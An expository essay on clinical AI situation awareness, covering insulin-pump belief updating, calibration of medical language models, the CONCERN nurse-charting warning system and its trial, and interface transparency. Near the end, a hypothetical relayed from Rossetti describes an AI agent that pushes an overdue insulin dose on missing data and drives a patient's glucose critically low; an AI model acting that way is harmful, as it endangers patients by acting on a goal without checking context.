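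An observation changes the system's belief about the patient only if it is more likely in some states than in others. If no observation arrives, the system can only project that belief forward in time, and the probabilities usually spread out, which makes the forecasts wider.

AI researchers call P(s | s′, a) a world model because it predicts how the world will change after a given action. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. The world model corresponds to a clinician's mental model, and the belief corresponds to the clinician's situation model of a particular patient at a particular time.

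Several recent systems learn both parts from hospital records instead of starting from equations. *Learning response-aware patient dynamics for respiratory support* (2026) describes one of them, MedDreamer, which infers the patient's state from measurements and then predicts how it will change under a chosen treatment. The paper's own model separates the change expected from the patient's condition from the change associated with breathing support, which is useful for any system that has to judge whether its treatment is working.

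A system that learns from patient records may rely on information that was not available during the hospital stay. *EHRWorld* (2026), for example, represents the patient's state by the current time, demographic details, the history so far and the diagnoses for the stay. It takes the diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write when the patient leaves. This is reasonable in a simulator that replays completed stays, but a bedside system would have to work with the provisional and sometimes mistaken diagnoses of the first few days.

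### What a risk score leaves out

Many clinical AI tools give a single number, such as a 30% risk of low blood sugar in the next four hours. In their review *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that static scores give little insight into how an illness may develop or how a different treatment would change its course.

A nurse cannot tell from the 30% whether the risk comes from too much insulin or too little food, or what the risk would be at half the insulin rate. The number is also hard to revise. If the nurse knows that the feed is about to restart, but the score's inputs don't include feeding, the nurse cannot enter that information. A situation model can use it because feeding is one of the causes the model represents.

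*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) argues that systems trained to recommend whatever clinicians did for similar patients, without forecasting the results, pick up those clinicians' habits and reason poorly about treatments the clinicians seldom tried. For sepsis, it proposes a model that predicts the patient's next state under different combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so that an AI agent can compare them before recommending one. This helps, but the model also learns from records of past care. If doctors almost never withheld a drug from the sickest patients, the records contain very little about what would have happened without it.

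A system that knows only the patient's present condition can also miss differences in how patients will recover. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) compared patients who had reached the same level of support by different routes. Their rates of recovery over the next 24 hours differed by 6.7 percentage points. A model trained on the patients' full histories predicted a difference of 6.4 points, while models that kept only a compact description of the patient's present condition missed the difference completely. The version of STAR that Uyttendaele and colleagues tested assumed that future insulin sensitivity depends only on present sensitivity, but a later version uses more data.

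Richer models can go wrong in more ways. Liu and colleagues warn that errors compound when a model projects far ahead, and Safavi-Naini and colleagues point out that in a chain of automated steps, a single misread laboratory value can go unnoticed and lead to a harmful recommendation. A risk score is much easier to check, because a hospital can count how many of the patients scored at 30% later had low blood sugar. A nurse deciding which patient to look at first may need only a score, but the insulin pump needs more because it chooses treatments.

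### A feed that nobody recorded

The update rule shows how much a system can depend on what staff write down. Suppose the pump's data indicate that the patient is getting no food. In this simplified example, the liver releases enough glucose to raise the patient's blood sugar by 4 mmol/L every hour, and each unit of insulin per hour lowers it by 1 mmol/L every hour. Insulin at 4 units an hour has therefore kept the blood sugar steady, but now the blood sugar starts to rise by 2 mmol/L an hour.

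One explanation is growing insulin resistance. If each unit now lowers blood sugar by only 0.5 mmol/L, then 4 units offset 2 of the 4 mmol/L, and blood sugar rises by 2. The other explanation is that extra glucose is entering the body, perhaps because a nurse has started a tube feed and not yet recorded it. If the feed adds 2 mmol/L an hour and the insulin works as before, blood sugar also rises by 2.

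Insulin resistance is common in sepsis, so the pump starts by assigning a probability of 95% to resistance and 5% to extra glucose. The rise is equally likely under both explanations, so the probabilities don't change. The pump adds insulin, which is sensible for now because the patient needs more insulin in either case.

Then the nurse records the feed. Suppose that such an entry is 90% likely if extra glucose is being given and 1% likely if it isn't, which allows for the occasional entry in the wrong patient's chart. The calculation is short:

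| Explanation | Predicted prior belief | Likelihood of the entry | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing insulin resistance | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | about 17% |
| Extra glucose | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | about 83% |

The entry has this much effect because it is 90 times as likely under one explanation as under the other. The pump can now keep the higher rate while the feed runs and prepare to reduce it when the feed stops.

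If nobody records the feed, later readings may not correct the mistake. Suppose the pump has increased the insulin to 6 units an hour. The sugar levels off, because 6 mmol/L an hour is coming in and the insulin offsets 6. If resistance really had halved the effect of insulin, the sugar would still be rising by 1 mmol/L an hour, so a pump that compared the two explanations could use the levelling off as evidence of a feed. But a pump that re-estimates sensitivity after each reading can instead change its estimate to two thirds of a mmol/L per unit, which fits the latest reading perfectly. Its sugar reading would then be correct and its dose suitable, but it would still be attributing the change to resistance instead of the feed.

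The wrong reason becomes dangerous when the feed stops. The pump projects a steady blood sugar, but only 4 mmol/L an hour is coming in and the insulin offsets 6, so the sugar falls by 2 an hour. From 7 mmol/L it would reach 3 in two hours and the threshold for a severe low less than half an hour later. A pump with a continuous sensor would detect the fall and cut the rate, although insulin already in the body would keep working for a while. A system that relied on a check every three hours could miss the fall until the patient was in serious danger.

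Sujan and colleagues warned that the hospital saying "if it's not documented, it didn't happen" could have catastrophic results if a pump followed it. Under the update rule, a missing chart entry can make the pump's estimate worse. If the pump treats the missing entry as an observation that is 10% likely with extra glucose and 99% likely without it, the probability it assigns to extra glucose falls from 5% to about 0.5%. This happens even when the patient did receive the glucose and the nurse was too busy to record it.

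Feeds stop often enough for this to matter. *Enteral nutrition interruption in critically ill patients* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of tube feeding in intensive care. In the median study, 68.5% of patients had their feed interrupted, though the studies defined an interruption so differently that the figures ranged from 11% to 100%. These studies did not address how often an unrecorded change of feed leads to low blood sugar, so the case for worrying about it rests on the physiology and the arithmetic.

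A pump could reduce the danger by prompting the nurse when its estimate of sensitivity changes sharply. An on-screen question about whether the patient is getting any new source of glucose would take a few seconds to answer.

### Charts and orders

Staff usually inform a system by charting, which takes work. With STAR, the nurse types the blood sugar, the insulin and the nutrition into the tablet. Glucosafe 2, a similar program at Geneva University Hospitals, removes some of the typing. The protocol for a randomised trial, *Glucosafe 2* (de Watteville, Pielmeier and colleagues, 2025), explains that the nurse enters each blood sugar into the patient's electronic record, and the program imports it from there along with the treatment data. This saves the nurse from copying figures between screens, but an error in the record reaches the program without anyone looking at it again.

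Some facts are hard to chart accurately. The Geneva trial excludes patients who are eating by mouth because the researchers can't accurately estimate how much these patients absorb. A note like "ate half of lunch" is useful to a colleague but too vague to be a good input for a glucose model.

If a nurse records at three o'clock that a feed began at one, the system should return to its estimate for one o'clock, add the feed and recalculate everything since. If it treats three o'clock as the start of the feed, it will still attribute two hours of rising blood sugar to insulin resistance, and will then predict a further rise. The system should also recalculate when a reading is corrected. For example, a blood sample drawn from a line that also carries glucose can give a falsely high reading, and the system may lower its estimate of insulin sensitivity as a result. When a nurse marks the reading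 as wrong, the system needs to redo that estimate as well as delete the reading from the chart.

Orders arrive before the event, so an order to stop the feed at noon lets the pump lower its rate in time. But staff may carry out an order late or not at all, and they do many things without one. *Interruption of enteral nutrition in the intensive care unit* (Uozumi, Sanui and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the 2013 records of 100 patients in a Japanese unit and found 567 interruptions of tube feeding, which typically lasted five and a half hours. Clear written orders existed for 12% of the stops and 8% of the restarts. The researchers could not determine the reason for 29% of the interruptions, but they could reconstruct the times from the electronic charts. A system that read the charts would therefore have learned far more than one that read only the orders.

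Figures like these should also affect how a pump interprets an empty chart. If staff recorded only 12% of new feeds, rather than the 90% in the example, an empty chart would lower the pump's estimate of the probability of extra glucose only from 5% to about 4.5%. Designers therefore need to know how staff on the unit actually document their work.

In one version of the insulin pump story, Sujan and colleagues describe a nurse who realises that the patient will probably need insulin but has no prescription for it. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives the order aloud and means to write it up later, but the pump normally requires an electronic order. Strictly enforcing this requirement would make the patient wait, or push the nurse into a workaround that the pump could not detect. The pump that Sujan and colleagues imagine allows a manual override and sends the doctor reminders to complete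 the order.

This solves the problem only for insulin, which the pump gives and records itself. If the doctor orders a steroid aloud and the nurse injects it by hand, the steroid can raise the blood sugar for hours before anyone records it, and the pump will search for another cause. A quick provisional entry of the drug, dose and time would give the pump the information it needs, and the doctor could complete the formal order afterwards.

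### Connecting the pumps

A direct connection between the feeding pump and the insulin pump would avoid both the delay and the typing, but most hospitals have been slow to install even simpler links. According to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert panel from the United States and Canada, 9% to 15% of US hospitals connected their infusion pumps to the electronic health record, a figure that comes from earlier work and dates from 2021. The share has probably risen since, but *Smart Pump Optimization Trends*, published in the trade magazine Pharmacy Purchasing & Products in March 2025, reported that most facilities still did not use two-way data transfer, although 83% used smart pumps.

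Safety concerns don't explain this. *Collaboration to Remove Barriers to Pump Integration With the Electronic Health Record* (2024) notes that two American safety bodies, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices and the Joint Commission, recommend two-way links. The evidence for these links is favourable but thin. Borrelli (2025) searched for studies of their effect on errors in giving drugs to hospital patients and found three. Two counted the kinds of error a link could prevent, and those errors fell by between 15.4% and 54.8% once the link was in place.

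A connected pump may still lack most of what a situation model needs. The usual link sends the order to the pump and returns a record of the infusion. Mamdani and colleagues point out that many smart pumps have no access to laboratory results, medical history or vital signs. An insulin pump with only this link would have the prescription but might not have the patient's blood sugar reading. Links can also spread mistakes. If somebody moves a feeding pump to the next bed without reassigning it in the software, the insulin pump will receive prompt, accurate data about the wrong patient.

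### Overrides, speech and cameras

Staff also give a system information when they override its advice. They do so at the moment of decision, and it takes almost no extra work because the nurse has to set the rate anyway. According to Seret and colleagues, nurses using STAR override its suggestion when they think it may be unsafe, for instance because the insulin dose looks high or the wait until the next measurement looks long. In an earlier study of STAR, staff followed the protocol 96% to 99% of the time, so overrides are rare enough to deserve attention.

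An override alone doesn't show why the user made it. A nurse who lowers the recommended insulin may know that the feed is about to stop, or may just be cautious at the end of a shift. Glucosafe 2 lets users add a comment when they change or refuse its advice. Free-text comments are useful to researchers afterwards, but a pump could make better use of two or three buttons for giving a reason, including one for a change in feeding.

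If the system could process speech, staff would not have to press buttons. Some American hospitals already use software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, and the same technique could pick up a verbal order as the doctor gives it. But the software could recognise every word and still get the meaning wrong. "We'll start the feed after the scan" is a plan, "start the feed" may refer to the patient in the next bed, and a colleague may object a moment later. Someone has to confirm the software's interpretation before a pump acts on it, so some of the work moves from typing to checking.

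Cameras require the least work from staff, because they can detect an action that nobody reports. Sujan and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation in which a bedside system recognised clinicians' actions, such as hand washing, with 95% accuracy. Video research has since moved from recognising actions towards predicting what comes next. Liu and colleagues' list of systems includes models that forecast the next scene of an operation, the progress of suturing and the steps of cataract surgery. An insulin pump would instead need a model of the bedside that can tell a nurse starting a feed from a nurse flushing the tube with water, even when a curtain or a colleague blocks the view.

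A camera that is 95% accurate is also less helpful here than it sounds. Suppose it detects 95% of new feeds and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none. If it reports a feed to the pump in the example, the estimated probability of extra glucose rises from 5% to 50%, compared with 83% after the nurse's entry. The camera misses feeds less often than the nurse forgets to record them, but it gives false reports five times as often, and this matters more when a new feed is unlikely. At 50%, there is good reason for the pump to ask the nurse whether a feed is running, but little reason for it to change the insulin on the camera's report alone.

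## What the system must know about itself and the staff

Asking the nurse about a possible feed helps only if the pump's 50% estimate is reliable and a nurse is free to answer. The pump therefore needs a model of its own competence and a model of the staff, in addition to its situation model of the patient.

### Calibration

Sujan and colleagues imagine a pump that displays an "uncertainty marker" when it switches dosing scales based on a 70% to 30% estimate. How much the marker helps depends on the pump's calibration. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the decisions it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

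Suppose the pump has made 100 choices between scales and clinicians have reviewed them afterwards:

| Pump's confidence in its choice | Choices | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | none |

Researchers often summarise such a record with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the decisions. Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

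That seemingly small error can double the number of mistakes that reach the nurse without a marker. Suppose the marker appears whenever the pump's confidence is below 80%. It then appears for the 40 less confident choices, 12 of which were wrong, but not for the other 60, of which 12 were also wrong. Half of the pump's mistakes therefore reach the nurse unmarked. If the pump had been right on 90% of those 60 choices, as its stated confidence implied, only 6 mistakes would have gone unmarked.

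A pump can also have a perfect ECE but a useless marker. This pump's choices were right 76 times in 100. If it had assigned 76% confidence to every choice, its ECE would have been zero, but the marker would have appeared either every time or never. For the marker to be useful, the pump's confidence also has to be higher for its right choices than for its wrong ones.

Even if the 70% is well calibrated, the pump shouldn't necessarily switch. Suppose the new scale gives more insulin, and switching wrongly would do three times as much harm as staying wrongly. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for switching and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for staying. The pump should therefore keep the present scale, even though it is probably the wrong one, and display the marker.

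### Unfamiliar patients

The 70% to 30% split expresses uncertainty about a familiar kind of case. The pump has data on many patients who needed each scale, and this patient falls somewhere between the two groups. A patient whom neither scale suits, perhaps someone whose failing liver releases very little glucose, is a different problem. The pump's two probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so if the readings resemble one group much more than the other, the pump may assign that scale 95% and display no marker. The 95% only compares the two scales and doesn't measure whether either is suitable.

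Engineers can add a third option, "neither", but the pump then needs a way to detect when it applies. It could compare each patient with those in its training data and flag anyone who differs greatly. This comparison detects only differences in the data the pump records, so without liver tests the pump might miss the failing liver.

The pump can also check its own forecasts. If it predicts a range that should contain 90% of readings, as STAR does for blood sugar, one reading in ten should fall outside. If misses are independent, three in a row should happen about one time in a thousand, so a run like that is good evidence that the model doesn't fit the patient. Readings a few minutes apart are not independent, so a pump with a continuous sensor would need a longer run. The pump can detect the problem this way only after its forecasts have failed, which is late if the next step is to call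 for help.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether medical language models decline to answer when they should, including on questions from which the researchers have removed some of the context. The benchmark uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the cases used to set it up, so conformal prediction, too, is better suited to uncertainty about familiar kinds of cases than to unfamiliar patients.

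### How well language models judge their own answers

Much of the recent evidence on whether clinical AI can recognise its own likely errors comes from language models answering exam questions. Systems such as insulin pumps do not make decisions this way, but hospitals are interested in using language models as advisers, and exam questions have known answers against which errors can be checked.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties, then asked them to rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% right and an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 88.6% right and had the lowest ECE, at 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but it was overconfident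 and had an ECE of 0.094. The older GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127.

The average ECE across the models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that tested a model on a general set of questions would miss this difference. Boie and colleagues go too far when they infer from an ECE of 0.10 that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, because a model that is right 80% of the time at a stated confidence of 70% has the same ECE but is underconfident.

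Other studies found worse results, mostly with older or smaller models. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), models usually rate their confidence between 80 and 100, and in smaller models the rating stays high whether the answer is right or wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about radiology reports and found almost no correlation between certainty and accuracy (0.124 at best). Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and a marker driven by ratings like these would hardly ever appear.

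*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025) compared AI models with people on general tasks and found that their confidence judgements were about equally accurate and that both tended to be overconfident. But the models did not consistently adjust their judgements after experience with a task. A nurse who has misjudged three patients in a week may become more careful, whereas a model may need its developers to recalibrate it.

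Two recent studies come closer to the problem of the unfamiliar patient. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions under two kinds of uncertainty. For the first, they added warnings to the questions, such as that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5, which got 82% to 84% right, was the only model with comparatively good calibration. This is a weak test, because the questions still contained all the original information, so a model could reasonably ignore the warning.

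For the second test, they replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information". This resembles the case of the patient whom neither dosing scale suits. The models varied widely in how often they chose the new option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. The test is slightly unfair, since a question may contain enough information and lack only the right option. Still, a model that is highly confident in a wrong answer has not detected that none of the other options fits.

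*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used problems designed to expose rigid thinking. It estimated confidence by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agreed. Even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy. This method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because its answers then agree perfectly.

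Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies, and larger models within a family tended to be better calibrated, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. But the figures give little reason to assume that a more accurate model will also recognise the cases it cannot handle. A hospital has to test that separately, with cases outside the model's range.

### A model of the staff

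A marker on the insulin pump is useful only if somebody sees it. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that team members, including AI systems, need to represent each other's mental states, such as goals and beliefs, and each other's resources, such as skills and capacity to process information. For the pump, this means representing who is present, what they know, what they are paying attention to and how busy they are.

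Some of this information is easy to get. The barcode scan identifies the nurse who started the infusion, and a list of qualifications could show whether that nurse has trained on the pump. But the nurse may have gone off shift since. If someone presses a button to acknowledge the marker, the pump has a record of the response but no evidence that the person understood. Silence is harder to interpret. A nurse who has left the marker unanswered for twenty minutes may be resuscitating another patient, or may have seen it, looked at the blood sugar and decided nothing needed doing.

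### CONCERN

The best-tested system that draws conclusions from staff behaviour is CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses). Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. They check the patient more often and write comments in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read the comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the method behind CONCERN. The developers look for patterns in how clinicians use the record, interpret them as signs of what the clinicians know and have decided, and test whether the patterns predict patient outcomes.

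CONCERN uses how often and when nurses recorded vital signs over the past 12 hours, and ignores the values. An extra blood pressure reading at an unusual hour counts even if the pressure is normal. The model also counts comments, notes, medicines given as needed and scheduled medicines that the nurse withheld. It searches the text of nursing notes for 21 topics, including chest pain, abnormal mental state and general concern.

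Comments on oxygen saturation show why this can work. Nurses told the researchers that they typically write one when they have to keep adjusting a patient's oxygen to hold the saturation normal. A warning score based only on saturation would register a normal value, while the comment indicates that the patient needs more and more help to maintain it.

The result is an hourly score in the patient list that nurses and doctors already use. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk and red means the patient is showing signs of deterioration. The developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, according to the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). Clicking on the colour opens a page with the factors behind it and the trend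 over 72 hours. Nurses don't have to enter anything extra.

CONCERN is only partly a model of the staff. Its developers fitted it to what happened to patients, such as death, cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care, and not to nurses' reports of worry. Worry is the developers' interpretation of why the patterns predict these events. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that a relative's alarm or a medical student's question may prompt an extra set of vital signs. The score can still predict well in such cases, but it reflects the concern of everyone around the patient.

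In records of past patients, an event 48 hours after a red CONCERN score was about as likely as an event 6 hours after a high score on either of two widely used, older scales based on vital signs. The developers often describe this difference as 42 hours' more warning, but it doesn't mean that CONCERN detects each deteriorating patient 42 hours sooner.

### The 2025 trial

Nature Medicine published the results of CONCERN's cluster-randomised trial in April 2025. The researchers randomised whole hospital units, because nurses and doctors who saw the scores for some patients on a unit could have treated the others differently too. The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022 in four hospitals from two American health systems. According to *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026), 37 units with 33,024 patients displayed the scores, and 37 units with 27,869 patients gave usual care.

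In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), according to Peter Liu's summary for JournalFeed. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis.

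The effect on length of stay was smaller than the 11.2% reduction, or more than half a day, first reported. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial investigators' 2026 correction, which puts the ratio at 0.96, a reduction of about 4%.

Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to have an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. Yin and colleagues note that more transfers can mean staff recognised deterioration earlier, and the lower death rate fits this reading. But some of the transfers may have been unnecessary, and each one takes up a bed that another patient may need. Liu suggests that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

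Rossetti supports early transfer with a follow-up analysis of 54 patients in the CONCERN units whose score had risen in the 48 hours before an unanticipated transfer. Each hour of delay between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death. This is weak evidence. The sample is small compared with the 1,013 hospital stays with such transfers that *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers* draws from the trial. If the odds rose by 28% with every hour, a ten-hour delay would multiply them by about twelve, which is hard to believe. Patients who waited longer may also have differed from those who were transferred quickly.

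The trial as a whole is much stronger evidence, though it has little support from other studies. Yin and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, which covered only care outside intensive care units and found no clear effect of predictive warning systems on deaths (odds ratio 1.22, 95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31). The inventors of CONCERN also led its trial, and Rossetti discloses a patent application on the technology. Trials by other groups would be valuable.

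### Did anyone become more aware?

The developers wanted CONCERN to increase the care team's shared awareness of which patients are at risk, but the trial measured only patient outcomes. Its protocol lists deaths and length of stay as primary outcomes, and cardiac arrests, unanticipated transfers and readmissions as secondary ones. It also includes plans for interviews and surveys on whether staff understood and trusted the tool. Syfrah's copy of the trial registration lists "inter-professional situational awareness" as a keyword but not as an outcome.

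The researchers did use SAGAT earlier, when they showed prototypes to 17 nurses and 6 physicians in six simulated cases. They analysed these sessions for themes in the clinicians' opinions of the tool, and this helped them design it.

The lower death rate therefore doesn't show that awareness improved. Doctors may have understood sooner that certain patients were in trouble, or they may equally have learned to visit anyone with a red score without understanding any better what was wrong. Either could save lives, but the second would protect the team less when the score missed someone.

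### Attention and workload

CONCERN infers concern from records that may be hours old. Eye tracking could show what clinicians are attending to at the moment. In *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations*, Gao, Das and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 40 clinicians, in ten teams of four, as they treated a cardiac arrest in virtual reality. Each clinician had one of four roles: leading the team, managing the airway, giving chest compressions or running the defibrillator.

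The researchers divided the scene into seven areas, such as the patient, the vital signs monitor and the other team members, and calculated how likely a person's gaze was to move from each area to each of the others. They used these probabilities to calculate entropy, which is high when it is hard to predict where the person will look next, and the self-loop rate, which is high when the person keeps returning to the same area.

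Clinicians giving compressions had the highest entropy overall, and those at the defibrillator had the highest self-loop rate. As the case progressed, the people giving compressions concentrated more on the patient and their own task. The leaders' probability of keeping their gaze on the monitor rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and they also watched their colleagues for longer stretches. This pattern resembled the one described by the distributed account of SA, in which people attend to different things and cover for each other.

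A live system could not safely act on such measures yet. Gao and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and treat gaze as a proxy for awareness, but a person can look at a monitor and fail to take in what it shows. The interpretation also depends heavily on the person's role. They interpret a high self-loop rate as tunnel vision in the person at the defibrillator, but the leader's rising rate as good supervision. Both interpretations are plausible, but a system would need independent evidence, such as answers to questions about the patient, to tell good concentration from bad.

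Workload is similarly hard to infer from one signal. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which automatic monitoring for excessive workload or insufficient training prompted team members to shift tasks, which improved their joint performance. On a ward, though, Gleason notes that nurses may delay entering vital signs when a shift gets busy, so a gap in the chart could mean a quiet patient or an overwhelmed nurse. If the insulin pump combined the gap with the number of alarms sounding nearby, it could estimate more reliably whether it's a bad time to interrupt.

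### Objections to monitoring staff

The case for this kind of monitoring is that staff know things no sensor detects, but often lack the time or standing to make others act on them. CONCERN makes some of that knowledge visible without extra typing, and deaths fell in the trial. A pump with data on which staff are free could send its queries to a nurse who can answer.

Nurses may object that these systems put them under surveillance. CONCERN scores patients, not nurses, and uses records that the hospital keeps anyway. But a manager could use the same records to see which nurse checks patients least often at night, and nothing in the technology prevents this. Gupta and colleagues observe that AI systems are likely to have goals, such as profit, that serve their designers and not the team. Rules that bar the use of the data for appraisal or discipline would protect nurses better, as would giving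 nurses a say in those rules. Eye tracking needs more justification than chart analysis because it collects data about a person's body that the hospital did not previously hold.

Hospitals could also ask staff directly about their concerns. The Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score has nurses report signs of concern, and *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (2026) cites evidence that it improves the identification of patients at risk. The paper also describes Martha's Rule in the United Kingdom, which lets anyone who is alarmed, including relatives, call for an urgent review. With these methods, the person decides what to communicate. The developers of CONCERN object that such scores add to nurses' paperwork. Nurses must also recognise a worry and put it into words before they can report it, and their behaviour may change before then. A ward could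 use both direct reports and behavioural signals.

A system may also draw the wrong conclusion about why someone acted. In a hypothetical example from Rossetti, a nurse withholds a patient's mealtime insulin because the patient's glucose is normal and lunch has not arrived. An hour later there is still no lunch, and the nurse gives the patient crackers. An AI agent tasked with shortening hospital stays detects only that the insulin is overdue under the protocol. It recommends the dose to a junior doctor, who gives it, and the patient's glucose falls to a critically low level. Rossetti advises developers never to assume that care was missed because data is missing.

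CONCERN's design limits this danger because it displays a risk and leaves the response to people. It can still be wrong about particular patients, partly because charting habits differ between units and between nurses on the same unit. Rossetti also reports that nurses wrote slightly fewer comments about patients whose primary language was not English, though they recorded vital signs about as often. Since comments raise the score, these patients could appear safer than they are. But average CONCERN scores for Black and white patients did not differ significantly, whereas two scores based on vital signs were lower for Black patients. Developers need to compare scores and charting this way for every group, because the model learns from how staff treat patients as well as from how ill the patients are.

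The hardest objection to answer is that nurses may change how they chart once they know charting affects a score. A worried nurse might add readings to turn a patient's score yellow. Gleason thinks this could be good because it would give nurses an effective way to show concern. The extra charting would stop being useful if everyone did it for every patient. There is also a risk of a feedback loop, in which a yellow score leads the nurse to check more often and the extra checks turn the score red without any new information about the patient.

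The trial offers some reassurance, because the benefit appeared even though nurses in the CONCERN units were trained on the tool and could see the scores. But charting may change further over several years, and not only because of the score. Rossetti expects AI to alter it too, for instance through software that captures data from sound and sensors. If such software recorded every observation automatically, the number of entries would no longer reflect a nurse's decision to check the patient again. Changes in charting can also help. When hospitals relaxed documentation rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, busy nurses kept recording essential clinical data and dropped routine entries, which left fewer records unrelated to concern.

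Hospitals can monitor for this problem by running the model in silent mode on some units, where it calculates scores without showing them. If charting on the units that display the scores starts to differ from charting on the silent units, the display is probably changing nurses' behaviour, and the developers need to check whether the score still predicts deterioration.

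## What clinicians need to see of the system

An insulin pump could have good models of the patient, itself and the staff, yet the nurse might know nothing about those models. The designers have to choose what to show on the screen, and the nurse sees only that.

Endsley divides what people and AI systems need to share into awareness of the task, of the agent and of the teamwork. For the nurse, awareness of the task means knowing the patient's blood sugar and everything that affects it, including the feed. Awareness of the agent means knowing what the pump is doing, how well it is working and whether it can handle what comes next. Awareness of the teamwork means knowing who is doing what, such as whether the pump or the nurse is setting the rate.

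Teamwork is the easiest of these to leave off a screen. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, wrote that operators need to understand, among other things, how the system's status affects their work and how their work affects the system's status. The National Academies add that the division of tasks can change during the work. If the pump's sensor fails and the pump stops adjusting the dose, the message "sensor fault" describes only the agent, and the nurse also needs to know that setting the rate is now the nurse's job.

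### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means showing, during the work, what the system is doing, how it interprets the situation and what it expects. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output, usually given afterwards. Endsley illustrated the need for transparency with the Boeing 737 Max 8, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A cockpit warning that two sensors disagreed would be an example of transparency, while an account of the software's logic, read later, would be an explanation.

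Transparency and explanation overlap, because a reason displayed at the time is part of transparency and also answers a "why" question. They differ mainly in when people can use them. The National Academies expect people under time pressure to decide from the live display, and expect explanations to improve their mental models for next time. When there is more time, as on a ward round, an explanation can affect the decision itself.

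Explanations can also encourage people to rely too much on a system. The National Academies cite experiments in which this happened even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. A nurse might trust the pump more because it gives reasons, whether or not the reasons are good.

Researchers disagree about how much a system should show people while they work. Some argue that systems that learn change too often for training to keep up, so people need a live display. Others argue that people in demanding settings are too busy to evaluate a system as they work, so they should learn about it beforehand or in a debriefing. The National Academies use a 2021 paper by Miller to represent this second view. For the insulin pump, each side is right about different information. Training can teach that the pump does not detect feeding, because that is true for every patient. Clinicians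 need a live display to see what the pump currently estimates about a particular patient, because the estimate may have changed since breakfast.

### Three levels of agent transparency

Chen and colleagues proposed a widely used model of what to display in 2014, for people working with military robots and planning software. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans.
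- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

A designer can show a forecast without the reasons for it, because the levels of the display, unlike a person's levels of awareness, do not build on each other. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) illustrates the drawback of leaving out the reasons with the example of a planning program that bases its plan on three constraints. If the operator has intelligence reports that make one constraint irrelevant, the operator can tell the program to ignore it, but only if the display includes that constraint.

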